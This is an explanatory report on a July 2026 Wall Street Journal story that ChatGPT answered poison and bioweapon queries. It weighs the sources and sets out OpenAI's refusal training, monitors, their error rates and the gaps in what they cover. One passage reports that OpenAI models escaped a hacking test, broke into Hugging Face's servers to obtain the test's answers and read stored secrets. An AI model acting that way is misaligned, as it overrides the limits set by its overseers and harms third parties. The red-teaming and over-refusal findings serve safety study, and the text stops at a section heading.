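# The July 2026 Wall Street Journal report on ChatGPT's answers to bioweapon and poison queries

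## What is the background to the report?

On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some of them had received detailed answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the authorities. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised the article for the technology site Gizmodo and included OpenAI's qualification that most of the queries concerned poisons.

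The users' queries date back to the summer of 2025, when OpenAI began to release systems that, as a precaution, it treated as able to help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

### Chatbots and what they know

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by having it predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. To predict the words of a chemistry textbook well, the model has to learn a good deal of chemistry. A second round of training, on examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, teaches it to hold a conversation and follow instructions. It also teaches the model to decline some requests, which researchers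 call refusal.

The model can give a would-be poisoner useful information even if its training text contains no weapons manual. Ordinary scientific writing explains how microbes grow and cause disease, how substances act on the body and how laboratories handle both. The model does not store the dangerous uses of this material separately, and a question with a harmful purpose may draw on the same knowledge as a student's homework question.

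A patient reader could find much of the same material with a search engine, but would have to pick out the right documents, judge them and fit them together. A chatbot gives one answer to the question as the user put it and will explain a difficult step again in simpler words. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says that models can draw on more sources than a person could handle, and can produce laboratory protocols and solve specific problems for people who know what to ask. The need to know what to ask is a real limit. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and could make little of the entries. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but turning the pieces into anything usable would still have taken exhausting effort.

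The issue is uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other sources allow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, another summary of the Journal's report, treats it as an open question whether chatbots create a new risk or only make existing information easier to find.

Developers try to keep uplift low with safeguards, which are any measures against harmful help. These include refusal training, account bans and monitors, which are separate automated systems that read conversations and flag or block the dangerous ones. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Some researchers would rather keep the dangerous biology out of the training text, a proposal covered in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

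### Why the same biology serves medicine and weapons

It is hard for a developer to decide which biology to leave out of an AI model. A scientist designing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters the body, how it evades the immune system and what makes one strain worse than another, and someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would want to know the same things. Such knowledge is called "dual-use", and the term also applies to a model's skills. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names three such skills: reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. These skills help to find drugs, but they could also help someone recreate a known biological threat. A typed query often gives little sign of which purpose the user has in mind.

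OpenAI also has a strong interest in the beneficial uses of biology. It wants biologists as customers, so it cannot have its models refuse to discuss the subject. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents that model as a way to develop better therapies, then turns to the harm that the same capabilities could do.

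AI companies worry more about biology than about fields such as nuclear physics. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a reason in Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025). He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for a biological weapon than for a nuclear or radiological one, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. A system that makes expert advice plentiful weakens that protection. Dario Amodei, a trained biologist who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far" the area that worried him most, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

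Barak's argument is weak in that it counts knowledge and laboratory skill together. A chatbot can supply knowledge in writing, but laboratory skill comes largely from practice, and a person can read a correct protocol and still fail to carry it out. OpenAI described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous the answers were is over how much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to do and how much in being able to do it.

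### Poisons, toxins and biological weapons

A poison is a substance that injures or kills through its chemical action on the body. It harms people who swallow, breathe or touch it, so a poisoner usually endangers one person or a few, although a large release of toxic gas can kill thousands. A toxin is a poison made by a living thing, such as a bacterium, plant or animal. Some toxins are deadly in far smaller amounts than most industrial chemicals, but toxins do not multiply, and their victims do not infect anyone else.

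Biological weapons in the narrow sense use pathogens, the microbes and viruses that cause disease. A pathogen reproduces inside its victims. If it also spreads from person to person, the number of casualties no longer depends on how much of it the attacker released, and the attack can grow into an epidemic. The most serious warnings about AI and biology are about such epidemics.

Two treaties cover most of this subject. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons and, unlike the older treaty, has a standing body of inspectors. Both treaties cover toxins. Whether they prohibit a poison depends on its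 purpose, because farms, factories and hospitals use many poisonous substances every day.

Both conventions bind states, which then have to pass their own criminal laws. Those laws do not necessarily cover every poisoning. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover a woman's attempt to injure a former friend with chemicals, which the court regarded as a matter for ordinary criminal law.

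OpenAI's statement that most of the queries concerned poisons changes how the Journal's finding reads. Someone who asks how to make a poison may be planning a murder, a grave crime but one of a familiar scale that police know how to investigate, whereas a request to make a contagious pathogen more dangerous could lead to far more deaths. Some coverage overlooked this difference, including CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), whose headline mentioned only the rarer and more frightening category.

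The statement also offers limited reassurance, because "most" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent, and even a small remainder of hundreds of users might be dozens of people. The coverage doesn't explain whether OpenAI counted toxins as poisons, as they are in everyday speech, or as biological weapons, as they are under the 1972 convention.

### From the June 2025 warning to the July 2026 report

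| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI warns that it expects coming models to reach a dangerous level of skill in biology |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first product that it treats as having reached that level |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discloses a break-in |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its own models carried out the break-in |
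| 25 July 2026 | The *Wall Street Journal* publishes its report |

OpenAI based its June 2025 warning on its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating its models' dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards each rating requires. Under the framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach that rating and promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Press accounts sometimes left out the words about training. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, referred to people with no scientific background, which is a more alarming claim because it implies the model could help people with less training.

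Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was more specific in an interview with the news site Axios. He expected some successors of o3, then one of the company's leading models, to reach the High rating. He worried that they would help people copy threats that experts already knew well, but he did not think models could yet invent new ones. He also said that neither 99 per cent accuracy nor one error in 100,000 would be good enough for the systems that detect dangerous use. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), and he wanted human reviewers to catch quickly whatever the automated systems missed. By the end of July 2026 ChatGPT had nearly a billion weekly users, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, so even a very low error rate can leave many errors.

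In its June 2025 post, OpenAI said that its models would refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects, they would give the general public high-level explanations but withhold the detail that a novice would need. OpenAI would monitor every product that used its most advanced models, with human reviewers as a further check. Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts, and OpenAI added that "in egregious cases, we may notify relevant law enforcement." This left referrals, in which a user's details or conversations are passed to law enforcement, to OpenAI's discretion. A year later, the Journal reported that OpenAI had made no referrals in these cases.

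OpenAI reports the tests behind the ratings in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests and safeguards. In the post, it also conceded that these tests rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It still preferred to act early, and wrote that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable.

The first High rating came within a month, for ChatGPT agent, which could operate a virtual computer on a user's behalf to browse websites, work with files and fill in spreadsheets. Nolan reported that OpenAI called the rating precautionary. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, said there was no definitive evidence that the system could guide a novice to something severely harmful. Barak agreed that nobody could say for sure that it could, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release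 the product without strong safeguards. He also rejected the idea that models only repeated what a web search would find, writing that this "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was.

OpenAI then released GPT-5 in August, which brought the issue to ChatGPT's general audience. The company also treated this model as High, but the Journal reported that it lowered the rating that autumn. CybersecAsia links the upgrade to GPT-5 to a surge in queries about weapons and poisons.

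The Hugging Face breach happened almost a year later. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off (OpenAI, 2026). The models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI's later technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

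The breach and the weapons queries were different kinds of failure. During an internal test, models took actions that nobody had asked for, whereas the Journal described members of the public who asked a finished product for something harmful and got it. But the Journal published its report four days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, when many people were calling the breach a "warning shot" (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The Decoder ended its summary of the Journal's report with the breach, directly after mentioning the criticism that OpenAI puts commercial interests ahead of security.

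The Preparedness Framework linked the two stories more closely. On the day the Journal published, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted specialists who believed that the models behind the breach had reached "critical", the rating above High, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, and one of the specialists conceded that the policy's wording was open to dispute. Readers who then learned from the Journal that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's biology rating under the same policy had another reason to be suspicious.

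The breach also drew attention away from the report. On 31 July Transformer credited the hack with a "vibe shift" towards slowing AI development and did not mention the Journal's findings. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in fourteen other states told OpenAI to preserve its records on the breach, but their letter did not mention weapons queries. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) raised both fears a week later, when he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development. His biological example was the news that scientists had used AI to create new viruses, rather than the Journal's report.

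## What did the Journal report, and how strong is its evidence?

The Journal's report rests on a handful of claims, most of them from unnamed sources. OpenAI's own comments support some of these claims. Two of the fullest retellings are Pearl's article for Gizmodo and Lee's (2026) for South Korea's *Electronic Times*, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*.

| Claim | Who made it | Retold by |
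|---|---|---|
| Since summer 2025, hundreds of users worldwide have asked about poisons and biological weapons | The Journal, with no more specific attribution | The Decoder |
| Most of the queries concerned poisons | OpenAI | Pearl, Lee |
| A high-school biology student could follow some of the answers | OpenAI employees | The Decoder, Lee |
| Some answers were "deadly accurate" | Biology and terrorism experts, through unnamed sources | Pearl |
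| One user spoke of harming family members | The Journal, with no more specific attribution | Lee |
| OpenAI banned the accounts and did not tell the authorities | The Journal, with no more specific attribution | Pearl |
| Such queries are becoming more common | Staff at several AI companies | CybersecAsia |

### The claims in detail

The Journal's "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and accounts of the report differ on what it counted. Pearl and The Decoder refer to hundreds of users, but Lee refers to hundreds of inquiries, which might come from far fewer people because one person can send dozens. The Journal probably counted users, since Pearl quotes the Journal's word "hundreds" and applies it to users.

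The accounts also differ slightly on dates. Pearl places the queries in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder and Lee describe a period that began then. The longer period fits better, because at least one conversation, in which a user asked how to make a toxin and spoke of using it against family, apparently took place in 2026. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (Kim, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, dates the exchange to early 2026 and reports that ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. Lee mentions a threat of this kind but doesn't say whether ChatGPT answered.

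If Kim's account is right, this is the most troubling case in the coverage, because the user had stated a purpose. That doesn't prove anyone was in danger, since people also type such things in anger, as a joke or to see how a chatbot will react. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers queries to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible and real, but none of the accounts explains how it judged this one.

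OpenAI employees made the comparison with high-school biology. The Decoder reports that employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release, so at least some of them had seen what the model was writing, which gives their opinion weight. But they were judging the text, and none of the accounts mentions a trial in which students or anyone else tried to follow the instructions. The employees' remark is better evidence of how clearly ChatGPT explained things than of what a novice could have made.

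The experts' verdict is more alarming, but its sourcing is less direct. In the sentence that Pearl quotes, the Journal attributes the verdict to "people familiar with the matter", meaning unnamed sources with inside knowledge, who may not include the experts themselves. The Journal also wrote that the experts reviewed the exchanges "for ChatGPT", which suggests that OpenAI arranged the review. If it did, the verdict is harder to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration.

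"Deadly accurate" is ambiguous, since it can mean very accurate or accurate enough to kill. An article on the Ukrainian site kv.com.ua, *ChatGPT и создание биологического оружия*, translates it as "extremely accurate". Another Ukrainian retelling, InternetUA's *ChatGPT довгий час давав рекомендації щодо створення зброї масового знищення* (2026), keeps "deadly accurate" and explains it as meaning that the answers contained enough information for real harmful use. Lee also reports that experts thought some answers were precise enough to help cause real casualties, and CybersecAsia refers to mass-casualty attacks. The Journal may well have meant the stronger sense, but a specialist would want to know which one the reviewers had in mind, because an answer can contain no errors and still be too general to use.

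Even on the stronger reading, the experts said this about only "some" exchanges. The accounts omit how many exchanges the experts read and who chose them. If OpenAI's staff had passed on only the worst conversations, the experts' verdict would be weak evidence of what the other users received.

All the reports that mention OpenAI's response describe action against the users' accounts, but some describe suspensions, which can be temporary, and others describe bans. Either measure stops further queries from that account, but it can't take back an answer the user has already read, and a determined person can open another account. None of the reports gives the time between the answer and the ban, which matters because a ban within minutes might cut a conversation short, while one after two weeks would come too late to keep anything from the user.

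The last claim in the table concerns the whole AI industry. According to CybersecAsia, current and former employees at major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers described a rise in queries about "mass violence". Sputnik's *美媒：美国担忧ChatGPT提供生物武器制造指导* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of Russia's state news agency, instead describes a rise in questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons and poisons. This narrower version fits the Journal's other findings better, but a Russian state outlet is a poor source for deciding which version is accurate.

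Neither account gives a figure for the rise, and even a figure would be hard to interpret. ChatGPT gained users throughout the period, so the number of dangerous questions would have grown even if the average user was no more inclined to ask them. Better monitoring would also find more of them. To show that the average user was asking such questions more often, a company would have to publish the number per million users over time and explain any changes in how it detected them.

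### Which chatbots gave the answers

The retellings link the answers only to GPT-5, whose risk rating OpenAI reportedly lowered. But OpenAI released that model in August 2025, so any queries from earlier that summer went to older models. By July 2026 OpenAI had released successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the user who spoke of harming family in early 2026 may have been talking to a later model. None of the accounts states whether ChatGPT agent, released three weeks before GPT-5, produced any of the answers.

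The version matters because developers change a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. If all the worst answers came from one version in its first weeks, OpenAI may have had a fault and fixed it. Bad answers from several versions over a year would suggest a problem that OpenAI's changes had not fixed. Lee reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards against one way users got around them. This suggests that OpenAI has fixed some of the problem, but Lee does not say when it made the change.

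Very little is public about chatbots other than ChatGPT. CybersecAsia mentions similar attempts to get dangerous guidance from other companies' products, and says these may have been malicious or just tests. It doesn't name the companies, give any numbers or describe the chatbots' answers. The Journal's sources included staff from other companies, but the accounts attribute to them only the general observation that such queries were rising.

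The Journal's report does not show that other chatbots were safer. ChatGPT had several hundred million weekly users, so it would receive many dangerous queries even if its users were no more likely to send them than other chatbots' users. The Journal also had sources inside OpenAI who knew about these conversations, and a similar problem at another company could have stayed private because nobody there described it to a reporter.

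### The Journal's sources

The Journal, as quoted by Pearl, described its sources as "current and former employees at the major AI labs, including OpenAI" and "policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons". These people had access to quite different information.

OpenAI's employees are the most important sources, because only people with access to the company's records could know what users had typed and what the company did about it. Employees also risk their jobs when they discuss confidential matters with a reporter. But a reader can't tell how many of them spoke, or how many had read the conversations themselves rather than heard about them from colleagues. Former employees may not know what happened after they left. Several people may also have relied on the same internal document, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

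Policy advisers and weapons researchers can explain why such answers might be dangerous, but unless they took part in the review, they had no obvious way of knowing what ChatGPT wrote. Lee names only one, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security work at the Future of Life Institute, which focuses on large-scale risks from technology. In the remarks Lee reports, Chaudhry discussed what AI might do for lone attackers and terrorist groups, not the banned users or the answers they received. The Journal also reported, and Sputnik repeated, that senior White House and Pentagon officials had discussed the danger during Joe Biden's presidency. Those discussions add no evidence about the users or the answers either, because Biden left office in January 2025, before any of the queries.

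OpenAI's comments are the best corroboration available, because they come from the company itself and some of them were against its interest. It told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, which it could not have done unless the queries existed and someone had sorted them, at least roughly. In the accounts of its reply, OpenAI defends its safeguards in general terms but does not deny that ChatGPT gave detailed answers, or that the company banned the users without telling the authorities. OpenAI would have had good reason to deny these central claims if it believed they were false.

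OpenAI's claim that most of the queries concerned poisons calls for more caution, because the company had an interest in directing attention to the less frightening category. If it had sorted the queries well enough to say "most", it could presumably have given the proportion.

Newspapers often have to rely on unnamed sources when they report on private companies, and editors at a large newspaper will normally want to know who those sources are. Readers still have to trust the Journal's judgement of them. None of the accounts mentions a published set of the conversations, even a redacted one, that an outside specialist could examine.

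### Errors in the retellings

Coverage by other outlets adds no evidence, because they were all retelling the Journal's article, some at second or third hand. CybersecAsia credits Gizmodo for part of its account, and InternetUA credits another news site, noworries.news. Several details changed as the story was retold.

The most consequential error is describing the users as testers. The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING*, a summary on an American Jewish news site, says that researchers and users tested AI models by trying to draw out dangerous information. The kv.com.ua article also begins by saying that users "tested" ChatGPT, but its next paragraph calls the queries real attempts to get harmful information, not internal tests. Pearl read the Journal's article as describing real use. He conceded that it "doesn't fully spell out" how the queries came to light, but thought it "strongly implies"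 that they did not come from a safety exercise. The bans support his reading, because a company has no reason to ban testers it has asked to probe its own product.

Some of the users may still have been testing ChatGPT privately, out of curiosity or for a social media post. Lee notes that nobody has confirmed whether they were preparing crimes or trying out the chatbot's reactions. Either way, they were members of the public. Researchers running a planned study would have chosen the questions and would know how many of them ChatGPT refused.

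Zakharova (2026), in *ChatGPT учил пользователей создавать биологическое оружие, пишет WSJ*, a report on the website of the Russian state news programme Vesti, wrongly states that users began asking such questions in February 2026. Pearl, The Decoder, Lee and CybersecAsia all date the start to the summer of 2025. The error may come from the conversation about harming family, which Kim dates to early 2026. If the Journal dated that example to February, a hasty reader could have mistaken it for the start of the whole episode. The mistake matters for judging OpenAI's conduct because it shortens the period by half a year and separates the queries in time from the upgrade that preceded them.

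Zakharova also writes that the events did not alarm law enforcement, which suggests that the police knew about the queries. But the Journal reported that OpenAI had not told them.

InternetUA makes two further claims that Pearl's account does not support. The first is that the Journal recruited the experts. That would make their review independent of OpenAI and the evidence much stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the Journal's wording. A newspaper that had hired the experts would not need "people familiar with the matter" to tell it what the experts had concluded. The second is that OpenAI admitted the problem. According to Pearl, the company told the Journal that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests and that it can disrupt attempts to misuse them, which is closer to a defence than an admission.

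CybersecAsia exaggerates how many people received help. Its opening sentence says that hundreds of users asked for instructions and that ChatGPT "had provided detailed, workable answers", which implies that all of them got such answers. The Decoder writes that only some did. Lee reports that the quality of answers to dangerous questions varied between users and that the exact number of cases is not public. Helping ten of 500 people would be a serious fault in a chatbot, but helping all of them would mean it had almost no working safeguards.

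The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the story in its online database of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), attributes the instructions to "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT", which extends the finding to products about which the Journal's report seems to have established very little. The entry also lists death and injury among the types of harm, although none of the accounts reports that anyone was hurt. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organisation's official view. Software compiled the entry from news articles, so it has no more authority than they do.

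Sputnik's headline and summary present the White House and the Pentagon as worried about ChatGPT now, but the article itself describes only the discussions under Biden, which were about AI in general.

### What is missing

The accounts leave out most of the figures that an outsider would need to judge how badly ChatGPT's safeguards failed. The most important is the share of dangerous queries that they blocked. Suppose that the users sent 2,000 dangerous queries between them. If ChatGPT gave detailed help in response to 20, it failed one time in 100. If it did so in response to 1,000, it failed half the time. Both cases would fit the statement that hundreds of people asked and some received detailed answers. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

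ChatGPT might also have refused some queries, answered others in general terms, and given part or all of a procedure in response to the rest. An outsider would need to know how many conversations fell into each group, and whether the more detailed answers concerned poisons or pathogens. The experts' comments are not enough to determine either. Most of the queries concerned poisons, so every answer the experts called "deadly accurate" may have too, but some may have concerned a contagious disease, which would be far more serious.

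The reviewers' names and criteria are also missing. Specialists in biology and in terrorism would probably read the same conversation differently, since a biologist can check whether the science is right, while a terrorism specialist can better judge whether an attacker could have used it. Neither judgement shows whether ChatGPT gave more help than a library would have. The experts might have answered all three questions or only the first, and their conclusions would be stronger evidence if the public knew which.

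The users' intentions may never become public, and OpenAI may not know them either. A ban shows that the company thought someone had broken its rules, which takes much less evidence than proving a plan to hurt anyone. Some of the banned users could have been novelists or students whose harmless questions a monitor flagged because they resembled dangerous ones. Human reviewers can catch some of these false positives before the company bans anyone, but none of the accounts of these cases describes how closely OpenAI's staff looked at them. A police inquiry could have shown in some cases whether the user had bought materials or made other preparations, but without referrals, the authorities could not start one based on these conversations.

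### How large is the number?

Measured against ChatGPT's audience, a few hundred people are very few. In October 2025, a few months into the period, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu (2025) in *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. As the Journal's exact count is not public, 500 will serve as an assumed figure:

500 ÷ 800,000,000 = 0.000000625, or about one user in 1.6 million.

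The proportion would be one in 4 million with 200 users and about one in 890,000 with 900. The 500 users accumulated over as much as a year, while the 800 million used ChatGPT in a single week. More people must have used it over the whole year, so the proportion would be even smaller. On any of these assumptions, the users OpenAI noticed asking such questions were a very small share of the total.

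The second condition matters because the Journal could report only the people someone had found. Pearl describes them as users who "were detected or otherwise known" to be asking, which would leave out anyone who phrased their questions so that no monitor flagged them. If OpenAI caught half of the people who asked, the true number would be 1,000, or one in 800,000. If it caught a tenth, the number would be 5,000, or one in 160,000. No public information shows which is closer. False positives would lower the number, since some of the 500 would have had no harmful purpose.

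The figure of one in 1.6 million is a share of all users, so it can't be compared with the error rate Heidecke discussed in 2025, even though it is 16 times rarer. Heidecke said that even one error in 100,000 would be too many for a system that detects dangerous use. Calculating that error rate for the Journal's cases would mean dividing the number of dangerous queries that got through by the number of dangerous queries people sent. Nearly all of the 800 million users asked about homework, recipes or computer code and never tested the safeguard. If another 800 million such people joined, the proportion would fall to one in 3.2 million, although the same 500 people would still have asked the same questions.

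The proportion also does not measure the risk that someone will be hurt. That depends on how many of the users meant harm, how much the answers helped them, whether they could get the materials and do the work, and how many people an attack would injure. The risk would also be spread very unevenly among the users. Nearly all of the 500 might be harmless, and most of the danger could come from one or two who were both serious and capable.

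## How are chatbots meant to block such answers?

OpenAI combines several safeguards because it expects each to fail sometimes. It trains its models to withhold dangerous help, monitors their conversations, bans users who break its rules, and gives vetted researchers fuller answers than it gives the public. It uses the full set for models with the High rating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the design, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, describes almost the same design for GPT-5.

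### What OpenAI tries to block

Training and monitoring use the same classification of biological content. Teran, a consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a nonprofit that also works on biological threats), likens it to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Red content is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, and the models should refuse to give it. Yellow content is practical help with altering, growing or spreading organisms that reproduce. Such help is dual-use, so the public should get only a general answer. Green content is ordinary scientific explanation, which the models can give freely.

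OpenAI and biosecurity experts also worked through how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. OpenAI concluded that the attacker would have to keep questioning a model for weeks or months. That gives the company many chances to notice, so a single bad answer matters less than an attacker's ability to keep getting them.

This reasoning doesn't fit poisons well. A poisoner may need only one good answer, and most poisons don't involve organisms that reproduce. In 2025 the monitors first checked whether a conversation was about biology, so a question about an ordinary toxic chemical might never have reached the closer check. It would still have come under OpenAI's general rules against helping with crime. On deliberately difficult test conversations in OpenAI's "illicit/violent" category, ChatGPT agent gave unsafe output 6.7 per cent of the time and the older o3 model 16.2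 per cent.

Most of the queries in the Journal's report concerned poisons, so the safeguards that OpenAI described in most detail may have been irrelevant to many of them. However, OpenAI has published only the main parts of its classification, and the rest may cover some poisons.

### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training works best when the user states a harmful purpose openly, and less well when the purpose is unclear or hidden.

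OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model, the slower version for harder questions, without counting the effect of other safeguards. One set of prompts came from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who were trying to get forbidden information. The model responded safely to 92.1 per cent of these prompts, compared with 82.9 per cent for o3. The other set resembled the riskier biology prompts that real users send, and the model responded safely to 95.7 per cent of those, compared with 89.9 per cent for o3.

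OpenAI chose hard prompts for both sets, so the failure rate for ordinary biology questions would be much lower. But hard prompts are the relevant ones for people seeking dangerous help. If users sent 2,000 prompts like those in the second set, a 4.3 per cent failure rate would produce about 86 unsafe answers for the other safeguards to stop.

Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about an infection. During tests of ChatGPT agent, specialist testers sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 25 of which were about needless caution in harmless biology conversations.

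### Safe-completions

OpenAI's older models either helped as fully as they could or refused outright, depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. On dual-use subjects, this meant they could refuse a scientist whose question sounded alarming or fully help someone who disguised a harmful purpose.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion, a training method that assesses the answer rather than the user's intentions. The model learns to be as helpful as possible without including anything the safety rules forbid. For example, if asked how researchers weaken a virus for a vaccine, it might explain the principle but leave out the laboratory procedure. A student would still learn something from the answer, and users would gain little by lying about why they asked.

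OpenAI reports that safe-completion made answers safer, especially on dual-use subjects, and made the remaining failures less severe. Its tests on biological weapons found a modest improvement. Testers who held or were studying for doctorates compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 and judged GPT-5 safer 60 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval, 53 to 67 per cent). When testers tried to get the most complete answers possible, the two models disclosed similar amounts of information, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. GPT-5 also differed from o3 in other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion.

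Safe-completion depends on a line between general and usable information, and OpenAI concedes that experts don't always agree on where that line is. Someone could also collect harmless pieces of information over several conversations and combine them. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices in one of its own trials gained little from ChatGPT agent. When safe-completion fails, the answer typically has too much detail, which is what the Journal described.

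### Monitors that read conversations

Monitors are meant to catch harmful answers that training fails to prevent. A small, fast model called a topic classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the chatbot's response with OpenAI's classification to determine whether the user may see it. The system scans the user's messages, the information the chatbot gets from other tools, and the final answer. A user who tricks the chatbot into answering may therefore still not see the answer.

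Two measures describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of dangerous conversations that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI reported these results in July 2025:

| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, finding biology conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, finding dangerous ones among difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

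The reasoning monitor missed about one dangerous example in six, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The test was deliberately hard, and included borderline cases and conversations that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. OpenAI accepted more false positives to catch more dangerous examples. It used the same monitors for GPT-5 and reprinted these results instead of retesting the monitors.

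OpenAI also hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack GPT-5's reasoning model. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible ways past its safeguards. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found one attack that got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing that weakness, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

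GPT-5 combined a fast model that answered most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and software that chose between them. OpenAI says that the biology monitors covered all traffic to the reasoning model and its smaller "mini" version, but it describes no such coverage for the fast model. It made this choice because it treated the reasoning model as the dangerous one. If some of the answers in the Journal's report came from the fast model, these monitors may never have checked them.

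### Why most flags are false

Dangerous conversations are so rare that most of the conversations flagged by even an accurate monitor will be harmless. As an illustration, suppose people have a million conversations about biology, 10 of them dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 9 or 10 dangerous ones.

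Dangerous conversations flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Share of flags that are dangerous: 9.5 ÷ 10,009.5 ≈ 0.00095, or about one in 1,000

The monitor classifies 99 per cent of conversations correctly, but nearly all its flags are false because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one. OpenAI's figure of 64.7 per cent for precision, the share of flags that are correct, comes from a test set full of difficult and dangerous examples, so precision could be far lower in everyday use.

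The volume of conversations also limits human review. Reading 10,000 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 830 hours, and users expect a reply in seconds. Software therefore has to decide whether to show an answer, and people can examine only some of the cases afterwards.

A developer can change the monitor's threshold, which is how suspicious a conversation has to look before the monitor flags it. A stricter threshold catches more danger but interrupts more harmless work. The results for the same million conversations might look like this:

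| Threshold | Dangerous conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 2 | about 1,000 |
| Original (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 0.5 | about 10,000 |
| Stricter (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 0.1 | about 50,000 |

The stricter threshold catches 0.4 more dangerous conversations than the original but flags 40,000 more harmless ones, or 100,000 for each extra dangerous one caught. Many of those harmless conversations would come from biologists and doctors, whose ordinary questions look most like dangerous ones. The looser threshold flags 9,000 fewer harmless conversations than the original but misses 1.5 more dangerous ones.

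The right choice depends on what a missed conversation could lead to. Even 100,000 interruptions might be reasonable if a missed conversation could help someone start an epidemic, but that many would be much harder to justify for information that any chemistry student can find in a library.

### Human review and bans

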